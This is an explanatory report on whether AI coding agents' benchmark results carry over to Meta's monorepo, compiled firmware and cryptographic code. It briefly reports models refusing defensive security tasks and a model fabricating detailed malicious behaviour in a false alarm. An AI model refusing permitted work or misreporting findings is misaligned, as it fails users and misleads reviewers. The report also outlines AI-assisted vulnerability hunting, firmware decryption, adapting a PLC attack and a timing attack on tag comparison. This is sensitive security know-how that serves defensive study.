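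Error messages and written instructions both helped. OpenAI's o3-mini built 33.1% of the projects when it had to write all the commands in one go, and 48.0% when it could read the errors and try again. When the agent first searched the project's documentation and linked web pages for instructions, the figure rose to 63.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained only 3.5 points from that search, perhaps because its training had already taught it more about how such projects are usually built. That training would help less with a tool it didn't cover, so even a strong model might depend on instructions for such a tool.

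Newer agents seem to handle public builds well. Quesma's *CompileBench* gave 19 models 15 build tasks from well-known projects, including one with 22-year-old code. Willison (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 solved all the tasks within three attempts. *RepoLaunch* (2026) describes an agent that built about 80% of the repositories it tried, across nine languages, but it also cites a benchmark in which agents had to set up each project before working on it and failed to do so in 65% of cases. These figures come from different projects and don't form a trend.

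The public projects that are hardest to build may be a better guide to industrial code than the rest. *PhantomRun* (2026) found that hardware-related dependencies were the main cause of build failures in four open-source embedded projects.

### Why can't an evaluator just re-run an old commit?

Most coding benchmarks restore a project to a commit (a saved version of the code) from just before a fix. The source code is easy to recover, but the libraries, compilers and servers that the build relied on may have changed or disappeared since.

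Even open-source builds can stop working over time. Nourry and Higo (2026), in *RELAY*, tried to rebuild 14,159 old versions of open-source projects, all of which had built successfully when OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service, recorded a crash in them. In 69.7% of cases, they could no longer rebuild the project and reproduce the crash. Package servers drop old versions, download addresses change, and maintainers retire the standard system images that builds start from.

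Many of these failures repeat across projects, so one repair can fix several builds. Nourry and Higo describe a rule that reads the name of a missing compiler version from the error message and installs that version. It restored 22 builds in seven projects. On a sample of 50 broken builds, such rules and an AI agent together restored 37 to 39. But the rules worked partly because somebody still hosted the old files. If a company deletes its only copy of an in-house compiler, an agent cannot download it.

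AI agents can also make builds less durable when they edit build files. Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026), in *AI builds, We Analyze*, examined 387 pull requests (proposed code changes) from agents working on public repositories. They ran a checking tool on 945 build files before and after the agents' edits. The agents introduced 364 quality problems in 66 of the files and improved 31 others. The most common problem (97 instances) was a wildcard in place of a library's version number. Such a build can pick up a new version of the library and break, even though nobody has changed the project's code.

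Developers merged 61.4% of the pull requests, usually without editing them. The study didn't compare agents with people, who may add wildcards just as often. GitHub Copilot also caused 226 of the 364 problems, so the total is weak evidence about other agents. The checking tool covers Maven, Make and two other public build systems. A company with its own build system would have to write its own checker or catch such problems in review.

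Re-running old code is even harder in a monorepo like Meta's. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) explain in *REAP* that much of what an agent uses there is outside the repository. Code search runs on remote servers that can search only the latest version of the code. Compilers and other tools expire after 30 to 365 days. The build system relies on precomputed indexes of the whole repository. These indexes expire within days or weeks, and current tools may be unable to recreate them for old code. Meta also keeps logs of past test runs only briefly, and company rules may forbid running outdated code near live systems.

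An agent working on last year's code would therefore get search results from this year's. It might find functions that don't exist in its copy, or try to compile old code with a compiler that no longer accepts it. If the agent failed, nobody could tell whether the model or the version mismatch was the cause.

### How Meta turned developers' requests into a benchmark

Jha and colleagues avoided this problem by using the current version of the code and removing only the solution. Their system, REAP, automatically builds a benchmark from real conversations between Meta's developers and an AI coding assistant.

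The assistant logs which of its suggestions developers accept and keep, so REAP can match a conversation with the code change it produced. REAP discards changes that came from more than one conversation. For this study, the researchers also used only conversations with a single request. The agent under test gets that request word for word.

REAP then reverses the change in the current codebase and leaves all other code as it is. Code that colleagues wrote after the change may contain hints, such as a call to a function that the agent is supposed to write. If someone has since edited the same lines, REAP may be unable to reverse the change, in which case it drops the task.

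More tasks become unusable in this way each month, so Meta has to replace them regularly. The replacements can be newer than a model's training data, which protects against contamination. But scores from different dates come from different tasks, so a model that scores higher in autumn than its predecessor did in spring may have had an easier set.

REAP uses fail-to-pass tests to grade the agent's work. It takes candidates from a service in Meta's build system that predicts which tests a change will affect, and keeps only tests that recently passed and that Meta hasn't marked as unreliable.

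REAP then removes requests that mention the finished change by its number, because an agent could use the number to look up the solution in Meta's internal tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorts the remaining requests into 17 types and rejects those that tests can't check, such as requests to explain code. An agent based on the same model then reads each candidate test and drops it if it is unrelated to the changed code.

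Two of the researchers checked samples of these decisions by hand. They agreed with the request filter in 29 of 30 cases and with the test filter in 12 of 15. With only 15 cases, the true rate of agreement with the test filter could be anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

Finally, REAP runs each remaining test three times on the code without the solution. The first two runs are only warm-ups, because Meta's build environment often fails while it is still setting up. The test qualifies if the third run fails and the log shows no known infrastructure problem. REAP doesn't run the test again with the solution in place, since it has already passed on current code that includes the solution.

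The three runs are therefore weaker evidence than three matching results would be. If an unrecognised glitch caused the third failure, the test might pass whatever the agent did, and every model would get an unearned point. Evaluators could find such tasks by running an agent that changes nothing, much as Jarmak did with other benchmarks.

### What did the models score?

The resulting benchmark, Harvest, has 132 tasks selected from tens of thousands of candidate changes. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?*, a newsletter article about the study, 47.7% of the tasks are in Hack and 18.9% are in Python. Meta developed Hack from PHP, and few other companies use it. The original SWE-bench is entirely in Python.

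The requests also differ from public bug reports. Developers use internal vocabulary, refer to earlier changes by number and assume the assistant knows the surrounding project. One wrote that a search filter wasn't working and pointed to a file with the behaviour they wanted. Requests for new features and for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, are more common than requests for bug fixes. The typical change is similar in size to one in SWE-bench, though, and most tasks have only one or two fail-to-pass tests.

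Jha and colleagues ran five models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks (58.2%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 the fewest (42.9%). GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied at 57.1%. With 132 tasks, each score has a margin of error of at least 8 points as an estimate of performance on similar work, so the top three models are effectively level. The 15-point difference between Opus and Haiku is harder to attribute to chance.

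An earlier version of the study, which called the benchmark ProdCodeBench, reported scores of 53.2% to 72.2% for four models. It used different sets of tasks and models, so the lower scores on Harvest don't mean that models got worse.

### Better tools and context files

Jha and colleagues also compared a basic harness with one that had roughly three times as many tools and resembled the editor that developers use. Models solved more tasks with the richer harness, and the differences between models shrank.

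The richer harness may have improved results because the agents found the right code sooner, which left more of their budget for testing. File searches made up 48.5% of GPT-5.1 Codex's tool calls in the basic harness and 11.6% in the richer one, while the share used to check its changes rose from 1.5% to 5.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 shifted in the same direction. But the harnesses differed in several ways, including a to-do list that only the richer one had, so it isn't certain that better search and checking caused the improvement.

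Jha and colleagues then added context files, in which developers describe their team's conventions for the agent. The files raised the solve rate by 6.4 points in the basic harness and slightly lowered it in the richer one. The researchers think the better tools had already given the agent the same information, so the files only added clutter. The files helped most with languages in which Meta has many conventions of its own.

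The pattern resembles Build-Bench, where written instructions helped the weaker model far more than the stronger one. However, 6.4 points on 132 tasks is about eight tasks. If a fifth of the tasks had different outcomes with and without the files, with one run of each, the margin of error would be about 7.5 points, which is larger than the 6.4-point difference. The slight loss in the richer harness could easily be chance.

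For a company with an in-house build system, context files are probably an easy first step, especially if its agents have few tools. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership recommends retesting the files after each improvement in the tools to see whether they still help.

### Which requests does Harvest leave out?

Harvest includes only single requests that led to an accepted change and that tests can check. Each condition excludes a different part of the work at Meta.

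The benchmark includes only single requests, so it leaves out conversations in which a developer and the assistant debugged something over several rounds, which probably involve harder problems. It also leaves out cases where the assistant made no progress and the developer gave up, because it includes only accepted changes. In the earlier version of the benchmark, about 65% of the accepted changes consisted entirely of AI-written code. A model tested on one of these tasks may only be repeating what it, or a closely related model, has already done.

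Requiring tests excludes changes to documentation and to the appearance of a page. The test filter kept about 84% of feature requests but only about 60% of the tasks that removed unused code, because deleting code rarely makes a failing test pass.

All this should make Harvest easier than everyday work at Meta, and Jha and colleagues say it probably favours clear, well-specified requests. The best model's failure rate of more than 40% is therefore surprising, especially since an AI assistant had already helped produce an acceptable change from the same request for every task.

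Part of the explanation may be that developers corrected the assistant's code before merging it. They may also have had unfinished edits on their own computers that the assistant could see and the agent under test couldn't. Jha and colleagues plan to restore such edits in future versions. Some tests may also require a name or behaviour that the request didn't mention, as happened in SWE-bench Verified. In these cases, the benchmark would underestimate how useful a model is to a developer who can supply the missing detail. However, a tool that shows the agent its current edits could also reveal the backed-out solution, which would inflate the models' scores.

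### Do agents do worse on larger projects?

Harvest consists of single requests and mostly modest changes, so it provides little evidence about jobs that involve a whole system, such as replacing an old program. The public evidence on such jobs is much less favourable to agents than SWE-bench scores are.

In *RepoMod-Bench*, Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked agents to translate 21 open-source projects into other programming languages. Hidden tests then compared each translation's behaviour with the original's. On average, the translations passed 91.3% of the tests for projects with fewer than 10,000 lines, 66.9% for medium-sized projects and 15.3% for those above 50,000 lines.

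Build problems explain very little of this decline. Li and colleagues installed the compilers in advance and gave the agents the exact build command, and at least 95% of each agent's translations built successfully. But code that builds may still do only a fraction of what it should. In one case, agents typically implemented 10 to 12 of a program's 52 or more commands.

The agents also stopped early, after 16 to 39 minutes on average of the four hours allowed per project, so a longer time limit would not have helped much. Sometimes one mistake ruined an otherwise good translation. For example, a line-counting error made one program fail 96% of its tests.

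The 15% result comes from translation, where the amount of work grows with the size of the project. It doesn't mean that agents can solve only 15% of tasks in a large monorepo, since fixing a bug in a million-line codebase may take two new lines. The models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are about a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. RepoMod-Bench is most relevant to companies that want to modernise an entire old system. Its results suggest that they should check how much of the system the agent has covered before relying on a successful build.

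### Why Harvest doesn't measure a transfer gap

Harvest has no matched public benchmark, so it shows how work at Meta differs from work in public benchmarks but doesn't measure a transfer gap. A matched benchmark would need similar requests from open-source developers, the same filters and harness, and tasks of about the same difficulty.

Subtracting Harvest scores from SWE-Bench Pro scores gives odd results:

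| Model | SWE-Bench Pro, public (%) | Harvest (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 | 58.2 | −6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 57.1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1 | 57.1 | −11.0 |

Two of the three models score higher in Meta's private monorepo than on public code. The tasks, tests and harnesses also differ, probably by enough to mask any drop in performance caused by private code and unfamiliar tools.

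*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison, although it tests code review rather than code writing. An agent reads a proposed change and lists possible problems, and the grader checks whether the list includes a bug that people later found and fixed. The researchers used the same method to collect 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two large private ones. On the public tasks, Claude Opus 5's top five comments included the known bug 71.9% of the time. On the private tasks, the agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5%.

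Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to differences between the tasks. Far more of the private bugs than the public ones could be recognised only by an agent that knew how the rest of the project worked, not from the changed lines alone. A matched control would have included equally obscure bugs from public projects.

An unfamiliar build system probably explains little of the drop. The agents spent most of their time reading and searching, and even Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns. Researchers could measure the build system's effect by giving agents the same codebase and tasks twice, once with a familiar build tool and once with one the models had never seen.

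## Do results on source code carry over to firmware and other compiled software?

AI models can find real flaws in compiled software without its source code, but the search costs more and the findings are harder to confirm. In the most detailed study so far, the security company Forescout tested its system on some software with source code and some without. The system found 99 real flaws, but Forescout could confirm only about a third of what it reported, and it missed 49 of the 82 already known flaws.

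### What compilation removes

When a compiler turns source code into a program, it discards whatever the processor doesn't need. Suppose a lift controller's source code contains the line `if (cabin_speed == 0) open_doors();`, with a comment warning that the speed sensor always reads zero for a moment after a power cut. In the compiled firmware, the processor compares the number at some memory address with zero and then jumps to another address. The firmware no longer contains the names or the comment, which may have been the only record of this sensor behaviour.

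Compilation also removes types, which show in source code whether four bytes hold a speed, a date or the location of other data. The original structure becomes hard to recognise as well, because compilers rearrange code to make it faster. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) explains that compilers merge functions into the code that calls them, write out loops as repeated instructions and change the order of operations.

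A decompiler does the reverse, producing approximate source code. It usually recovers the conditions, loops and calls between functions well enough to follow. It can't recover the names, so the lift company's line might come back as `if (DAT_2000 == 0) FUN_0800();`. An agent can still work out that something happens when a number is zero, but it has to infer from the surrounding code that the number is a speed.

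The decompiler also has to guess the types, and a wrong guess can make correct code look flawed. If it shows one 64-byte buffer as eight separate variables, a harmless 64-byte copy into the first seems to overwrite the other seven. An agent that trusts this output will report a memory error.

Results therefore depend on the decompiler as well as the model. Grabowski and colleagues tried decompiling a 50 MB web server written in Go. Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, took 40 minutes to load it and gave incorrect output. IDA Pro, a commercial decompiler, took five minutes and produced usable code. An evaluator who gave an agent only Ghidra would have blamed the model for Ghidra's poor handling of Go.

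### Why is it hard to run firmware?

Running the program is the best way to find out whether a suspected flaw is real, but an evaluator who has only a downloaded update file lacks the chip, sensors and motors that the firmware is designed to use.

An emulator can imitate the missing hardware, but often imperfectly. The lift firmware might check its door sensor when it starts. If the emulator doesn't imitate that sensor, the firmware reports a fault and stops before the agent can reach the code it is testing, so a real flaw there stays unproven. A crash in the emulator may also come from a badly imitated chip and never happen on a real lift. Some industrial processors are so unusual that no good emulator exists for them.

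Finite State (2026), a company that sells firmware analysis, reported on a six-month examination of 35 firmware images from routers, industrial controllers, car electronics and simpler devices. Its AI system identified 802 possible flaws of one serious type that survived a first round of checks. The company's researchers demonstrated 68 of them (8.5%) on the shipped software. They listed emulation and processors without established testing tools among the obstacles.

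Some of the other 734 are probably false alarms, but others may be real flaws in code that the researchers couldn't get running. So 8.5% is a minimum for the system's accuracy, and the true figure could be several times higher. An evaluator with source code and a working device could settle many of the open cases.

### Forescout's search of ten network stacks

Forescout's *Finding Critical Infrastructure Bugs with Off-the-Shelf AI*, published on 12 November 2026, covered ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets a device communicate over a network. Manufacturers build the same few stacks into many products, so one flaw can affect medical devices, factory equipment and building controls at once. Some of the stacks were open source and others were available only as compiled binaries, according to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left*.

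Forescout already knew this kind of software well from *Project Memoria*, an 18-month investigation in 2020 and 2021 in which its researchers and their partners found 97 flaws in 14 stacks. The new study included seven of those stacks.

The researchers used records from their earlier work to write 32 scanning rules, each describing a code pattern that often indicates a flaw. Scanners used these rules to flag suspicious code. Agents based on Claude models then judged whether an outsider could reach that code and whether the flaw would have consequences. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, and researchers could step in to guide it.

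The system produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99, of which 66 were new. Forescout rated 52% of the new flaws as high or critical in severity. It reported 54 of the 66 to the developers because it believed they still affected current versions. Several projects have issued fixes and Siemens has identified affected products, so at least some of the flaws have evidence from outside Forescout.

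Two ratios describe the result. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of known flaws that the system found:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{99}{312} \approx 32\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{33}{82} \approx 40\%$$

The precision figure may be slightly too low because, as at Finite State, a researcher can fail to confirm a real flaw. Treating the 82 known flaws as a sample gives a 95% interval for recall of about 30% to 51%.

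For new software, even 40% may be too high. The scanning rules came from earlier investigations of similar code, some of it in the same stacks, which made it easier for the system to find flaws like those in the comparison list. Descriptions of many of the known flaws have also been public for years, and the models may have seen them in training. A company whose firmware nobody has studied would have neither the tailored rules nor the published descriptions.

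The system did best on memory errors in code that processes network traffic and worse on mistakes in a program's logic or design. Memory errors break rules that apply to every C program, but a design mistake may break a rule specific to the product, and compilation removes most of the clues to what that rule was.

### What did the missing source code cost?

Automated inspection of the binary-only stacks cost about six times as much as inspection of those with source code and took about twice as long. The amounts were small enough that the extra cost won't deter many people. Inspecting all ten stacks cost $935. If half of them had been binary-only, that would come to about $27 for a stack with source code and $160 for one without.

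The cost per real flaw may have risen by more than six times. If the agents' reports on binary-only stacks were half as likely to be right as those on stacks with source code, each confirmed flaw there would have cost 12 times as much to find. The 32% precision figure combines both groups, so we can't tell from it whether this happened. Help Net Security notes only that reconstructing a program from its compiled form can introduce errors and lead to false alarms.

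Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours* gives a price of $2.58 per finding, which is $935 divided by the 362 initial findings, including duplicates and false alarms. The estimated cost of running the software raises the total to between $1,200 and $2,300, or $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw.

The automated analysis took about 10 hours and human validation about 80, or about 15 minutes for each of the 312 candidates. At an assumed $100 an hour, validation would cost $8,000, several times the bill for the models. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports Forescout's estimate that the same work would have taken nine months without AI. If that means one person working full time, or roughly 1,500 hours, the system made the work about 17 times faster. The 90 hours exclude the time Forescout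 spent writing the rules, preparing the software to run and refining the agents' instructions. A manufacturer starting from nothing would have to do all of that first.

### How many flaws did everyone miss?

Measuring recall against the experts' list of known flaws assumes that the list is complete, but the system confirmed 66 flaws that weren't on it.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method gives a rough idea of the total number of flaws here. The first catch was 82 known flaws, the second was the 99 that Forescout confirmed, and 33 were in both:

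$$N \approx \frac{82 \times 99}{33} = 246$$

People and AI together had found 148 different flaws, so by this estimate nearly 100 remained. The estimate is crude. Three of the ten stacks weren't part of Project Memoria, and including flaws that earlier researchers had no chance to find raises the estimated total. Both searches also probably found the easiest flaws, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total. Still, the overlap is so small that neither search is likely to have found most of the flaws.

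An earlier Forescout test from 2026 had a similar result on OpenNDS, an open-source program for managing guest access to Wi-Fi networks. With a single prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw that Forescout's experts had missed. A more elaborate system of agents then found two others but missed the first. Forescout added more rules and found a fourth. Source code was available throughout, so low recall isn't only a problem with compiled software.

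### Are false alarms worse without source code?

The studies so far can't settle this. Their confirmation rates vary widely, but so do their targets and methods:

| Study | Software | Candidates | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Linux kernel, open source | 2,300 | 1,700 | 74% |
| Forescout, OpenNDS | open source | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Forescout, network stacks | with and without source | 312 | 99 | 32% |
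| Finite State | firmware without source | 802 | 68 | 8.5% |

The OpenAI figures come from Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Anyone can read the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and run it on an ordinary computer, which must have helped OpenAI reproduce so many of the bugs. But OpenAI also used an unreleased model specialised in security and spent about $1.2 million, around 500 times Forescout's highest estimate for its ten stacks.

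The rate also depends on which alerts are counted. The agents on OpenNDS began with 72 alerts and discarded 66 before anybody tested the remaining six. Of all 72 alerts, 3% were real. All the rates in the table were calculated after some filtering, and each team filtered differently.

False alarms were common even when agents could read everything. Forescout also gave eight models a single prompt and five attempts each at finding flaws in an older version of OpenNDS. It classified 28 of the 40 runs as false alarms and only five, three of them by Opus 4.6, as finding a serious flaw. To isolate the effect of compilation, a study would have to give the same model the same program both as source code and in compiled form.

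### BinaryAudit

BinaryAudit, a benchmark from Quesma, which also made CompileBench, comes closer to a controlled test. Grabowski and colleagues took open-source servers and other network programs, added hidden malicious code to some of them and compiled them. An agent gets a compiled program and free decompilers. In most tasks, it must decide whether the program contains malicious code and, if so, give the function's location. The evaluators made the changes themselves, so they don't have to confirm each report by hand.

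The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the hidden changes. Gemini 3 Pro found 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 found 37%. The evaluators hadn't tried hard to disguise the changes and thought a skilled person would spot them fairly easily.

The frontier models that the evaluators checked could always use the tools to load a program and run basic commands, but they had difficulty deciding where to look and what the code was for. In one task, Opus 4.6 found the right function, decided that it belonged to a legitimate feature and moved on. The original names and comments might have prevented that mistake.

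On clean programs, the models raised false alarms 28% of the time. In one false alarm, Gemini 3 Pro described in detail malicious behaviour that did not exist in the source code. The evaluators had the source to check against, but someone examining a competitor's firmware would not, and might spend days investigating such a report.

By late November 2026, the leaderboard in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* covered 26 models. The top detection rate was still 49%, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had also reached, with false alarms on 17% of clean programs. If a company used a model with these rates to screen 1,000 programs, one of which had been tampered with, it would get about 170 false alarms and have a roughly even chance of missing the real case.

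GPT-5.2 Codex at its highest reasoning setting did much better on this measure, raising no false alarms while finding 46% of the changes. However, BinaryAudit has only 33 tasks. Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.5* lists 99 runs for Opus 4.5, three for each task. Even if all 99 runs had been on clean programs, a perfect record would not rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3%. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a rate below 0.001%.

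With so few tasks, the detection rates have a margin of error of at least 17 points, so the top models are effectively tied. The 49% result also dates from February, and models have become much better at other security work since then. It is therefore better evidence of what was difficult about compiled code in early 2026 than of what the strongest models can do in December.

### Do good coding models do well on compiled code?

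Several models have scores on both BinaryAudit and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, which makes a rough comparison possible. The table shows six of the newer ones:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro, public (%) | BinaryAudit, detection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | 59.1 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9 | 37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.3 | 44 |
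| GPT-5.2 | 29.9 | 18 |

Of these six models, the one with the best coding score is tied for last on compiled programs. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.2, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Without GPT-5.4, it rises to nearly 0.9. Coding scores may therefore predict results on compiled programs reasonably well for most models but very poorly for some, and a buyer can't tell in advance which models those are.

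GPT-5.4's low score may reflect refusals or its reasoning setting rather than a lack of skill. In Forescout's earlier tests, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Codex, refused two tasks that involved building working attacks. BinaryAudit's tasks are defensive, but a cautious model might decline some of them too, and a refusal would count as a failure. Scores can also depend heavily on reasoning effort. GPT-5.2 Codex found 9% of the changes at its ordinary setting and 46% at the highest.

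Fixing a bug and finding hidden code are different tasks, so the difference between the two columns doesn't measure how well results on source code carry over to compiled software. Scores within BinaryAudit also depend on which tasks are counted. Opus 4.5 scores 58% when the total includes operating the tools and recognising clean programs, 21 points above its detection rate.

The benchmark may also be easier than closed firmware in one respect. Models have probably seen the source code of these open-source servers in training, so they may recognise what a nameless function does.

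### Two repeats of human research

Researchers at Claroty, a company that secures industrial equipment, found five flaws in the firmware of an industrial video intercom after several hours of analysis. Claroty later gave the same update file to Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote a report describing numerous flaws in less than 10 minutes. Most of these flaws were already known, but the technical details had never been published, so the model is unlikely to have learned them in training.

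The model had a lot of help from the researchers, who wrote detailed instructions on how to analyse compiled software, connected it to a decompiler and directed it to the part of the firmware they knew to be most exposed. The test shows a large gain in speed on one device. Claroty doesn't say how many of the five flaws the model found again or how many of its reports were wrong, so readers can't calculate its recall or precision. Most of its findings were already known, but that doesn't mean it found most of the known flaws.

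*Cracking Firmware with Claude*, from the security-testing firm Bishop Fox, describes a harder task: decrypting the firmware of a network appliance. Manufacturers often encrypt firmware so that outsiders can't examine it. A senior researcher at the firm had previously worked out how to decrypt this appliance's firmware. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the same problem when the firm gave it a one-line instruction and an already decrypted set of files from another version of the product.

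People intervened twice, although Bishop Fox's account in places counts only one intervention. They suggested a new approach when the model kept repeating one that had failed, and later asked whether it had tried a different setting. The firm concluded that the model had a senior researcher's knowledge but couldn't reliably tell when it was stuck. The researchers knew that a solution existed, so they could tell when a hint was worth giving. On a new product, nobody would know whether the model was stuck or the problem was impossible. The appliance was also virtual and could run on ordinary computers, which avoided the usual hardware problems.

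### Does secret source code still protect a product?

*Open Source is the Tip of the Iceberg*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, argues that manufacturers should now assume that keeping source code private gives no protection. Many have assumed that outsiders will find fewer flaws if they can't read the code. The piece also points out that proprietary code may contain more undiscovered flaws than open-source code because fewer people have examined it.

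Recent work on ordinary desktop software supports part of this argument. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) reports that agents from the security company Intezer rebuilt readable source code for three compiled or packaged programs, none of them firmware. In the best-documented case, a comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions to the rebuilt version. Another rebuilt program still had gaps, and Intezer didn't publish the time or cost. Intezer recommends that vendors scramble their code before shipping it, which it says makes the code harder for agents to reverse engineer.

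Hardware still seems to provide some protection. In a separate Forescout experiment, researchers used Claude to adapt a known attack from one industrial controller to another model from the same manufacturer. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that this took eight and a half hours and $536, and that the researchers repeatedly steered Claude away from dead ends. They also had the physical controller to test on. Forescout concluded that "substantial barriers remain". TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* describes such attacks as impractical for criminals for now. The expert time required is a more plausible reason than the $536, and newer models may need less of it.

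How much protection remains depends on what the other side needs. Suppose a product has five serious flaws and a search has a 40% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^5 \approx 92\%$$

The chance of finding all five is about 1%. An attacker may need only one, while a manufacturer that wants a safe product must find them all. Even if lacking the source code halved the chance of finding each flaw to 20%, an attacker would still find at least one 67% of the time.

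The evidence therefore suggests that keeping source code secret no longer does much to stop outsiders from finding some vulnerabilities in firmware that anyone can download. There is weaker evidence that they can find most of the vulnerabilities, or turn the ones they find into a working attack on a physical device. Firmware that outsiders can't obtain or decrypt is better protected, though Claroty expects that protection to weaken too.

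Unlike an outsider, the code's owner has the source code's names and comments, the test equipment and engineers who can say whether a report is right. The owner can also run the same search before the product ships, for a sixth of the price if Forescout's cost ratio holds elsewhere. Anthropic expects defenders to benefit most in the long run but thinks attackers could gain first if AI companies release models carelessly.

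That advantage disappears when the owner no longer exists. One of Forescout's targets was the firmware of a discontinued wireless access point, where the system found seven further flaws specific to the device. The manufacturer had gone out of business, so nobody was left to write a patch.

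## Why is cryptographic code hard to evaluate?

Cryptographic code can pass every test of its output and still leak its key, so passing such tests, the usual way of grading code, is weak evidence that it is secure. AI models have found serious flaws in well-known open cryptographic libraries, but no public study seems to have measured how well they do on a company's own cryptographic code.

### A correct comparison that leaks a secret

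Suppose the lift company's technicians send commands to its lifts over a network. Each command carries an authentication tag, a 16-byte value that the sender computes from the command and a secret key. The lift's controller also computes the tag, and obeys the command only if the two match. A forger without the key has to guess the tag from 2¹²⁸ possible values.

The obvious way to compare two tags is to go byte by byte and stop at the first mismatch. This accepts every correct tag and rejects every wrong one, so it passes any test of its output. But it takes slightly longer when the first byte is right, and longer again when the second is right too. A forger who can measure the difference needs at most 256 guesses for each byte:

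$$16 \times 256 = 4{,}096 \quad \text{instead of} \quad 2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

Real timings are noisy, so the forger would have to repeat each guess many times. Even with 10,000 repeats per guess, the attack would take about 41 million messages, or roughly 11 hours at 1,000 messages a second.

A safe version always checks all 16 bytes before returning a result, so the time it takes doesn't depend on how many bytes were correct.

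Code is "constant-time" if its running time doesn't depend on any secret. *DALC-CT* (2026) traces timing attacks to 1996, when Paul Kocher showed that carefully measuring running time could reveal the secret keys of RSA and other systems. To prevent this, code must not use a secret to choose which instructions to run or which memory address to read. Arithmetic can also leak secrets through its timing. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a division that may finish sooner when the divisor is one.

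### Flaws that ordinary tests rarely trigger

Many encryption methods need a nonce, a value that the program must never use twice with the same key. Reusing one can expose messages or let someone forge them. A test that encrypts and decrypts one message will pass even if the program reuses nonces. On the lift controller, the nonce might be a counter in memory that restarts from zero after a power cut, so a tester would have to cut the power to see the problem. Forescout's system also had difficulty detecting supposedly random values that were predictable.

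Other flaws let a program accept something it should reject, and tests cover only the bad inputs that somebody thought of. Botan, an open-source cryptographic library, had a function whose name suggested that it checked whether a certificate, a digital proof of identity, was on a trusted list. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026), it checked only whether some certificate on the list had matching identifying details. Botan's developers then wrote new code that relied on the function to compare the certificates themselves, so Botan could accept a false certificate. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, yet a reviewer who read either piece of code alone could easily have missed it.

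Formal verification helps by providing a computer-checked proof that code meets a specification, but the proof covers only the properties that the specification states correctly. Symbolic Software (2026) reported 16 bugs in libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formally verified cryptography. One encryption routine silently dropped its authentication tag, and some of the bugs were in the specifications themselves.

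### How a compiler undid Kyber's protection

Compiling constant-time source code can produce a program that is no longer constant-time. The best-documented recent example is Kyber, which NIST has standardised as ML-KEM. It is a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, and is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Kyber's designers published a reference implementation, which several other libraries copied.

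One function in it goes through a secret message bit by bit and stores 0 or 1,665 for each bit. A simple "if the bit is one" check would leak the bit through timing, so the designers turned each bit into a mask of all zeros or all ones and combined the mask with 1,665 so that the processor would run the same instructions either way.

Purnal (2024) reported in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* that recent versions of Clang, a widely used compiler, could remove this protection. His employer, PQShield, which sells post-quantum cryptography software, explains that Clang's optimiser detected that the mask had only two possible values and replaced the calculation with a branch, an instruction that skips ahead depending on the bit, because branches are usually faster. In PQShield's simplified example, the protected and unprotected source code compiled to the same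 instructions. A demonstration on Purnal's laptop recovered a secret key in less than 10 minutes.

The leak depended on the compiler settings. For example, it appeared when Clang optimised for small size, which firmware developers often choose because their chips have little memory. However, Purnal's list covers only x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers. The processor also matters. In the discussion of Purnal's report, Michael Scott showed a function from another project that compiled safely for x86 but got a branch when he compiled it for RISC-V, a different processor design.

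Kyber's developers fixed the problem by moving the sensitive step into a separate file, so that the optimiser could no longer detect that the mask had only two values. Within two hours, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asked whether a common setting that optimises across files would break the fix.

Bernstein recommends automatic checks on the compiled program. By late June 2024, his benchmarking project was running one such checker, TIMECOP, on 1,307 implementations. TIMECOP can miss code that the program doesn't run during the test, and it doesn't support every processor instruction. Another approach is a compiler that preserves the protection. *Formalization of security* (2026) describes computer-checked proofs that two specialised compilers do this, one of them a slightly modified CompCert, a C compiler. *FreeSBee* (2026) adds a step to CompCert that removes timing differences automatically,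 though its evaluation covers only one test application.

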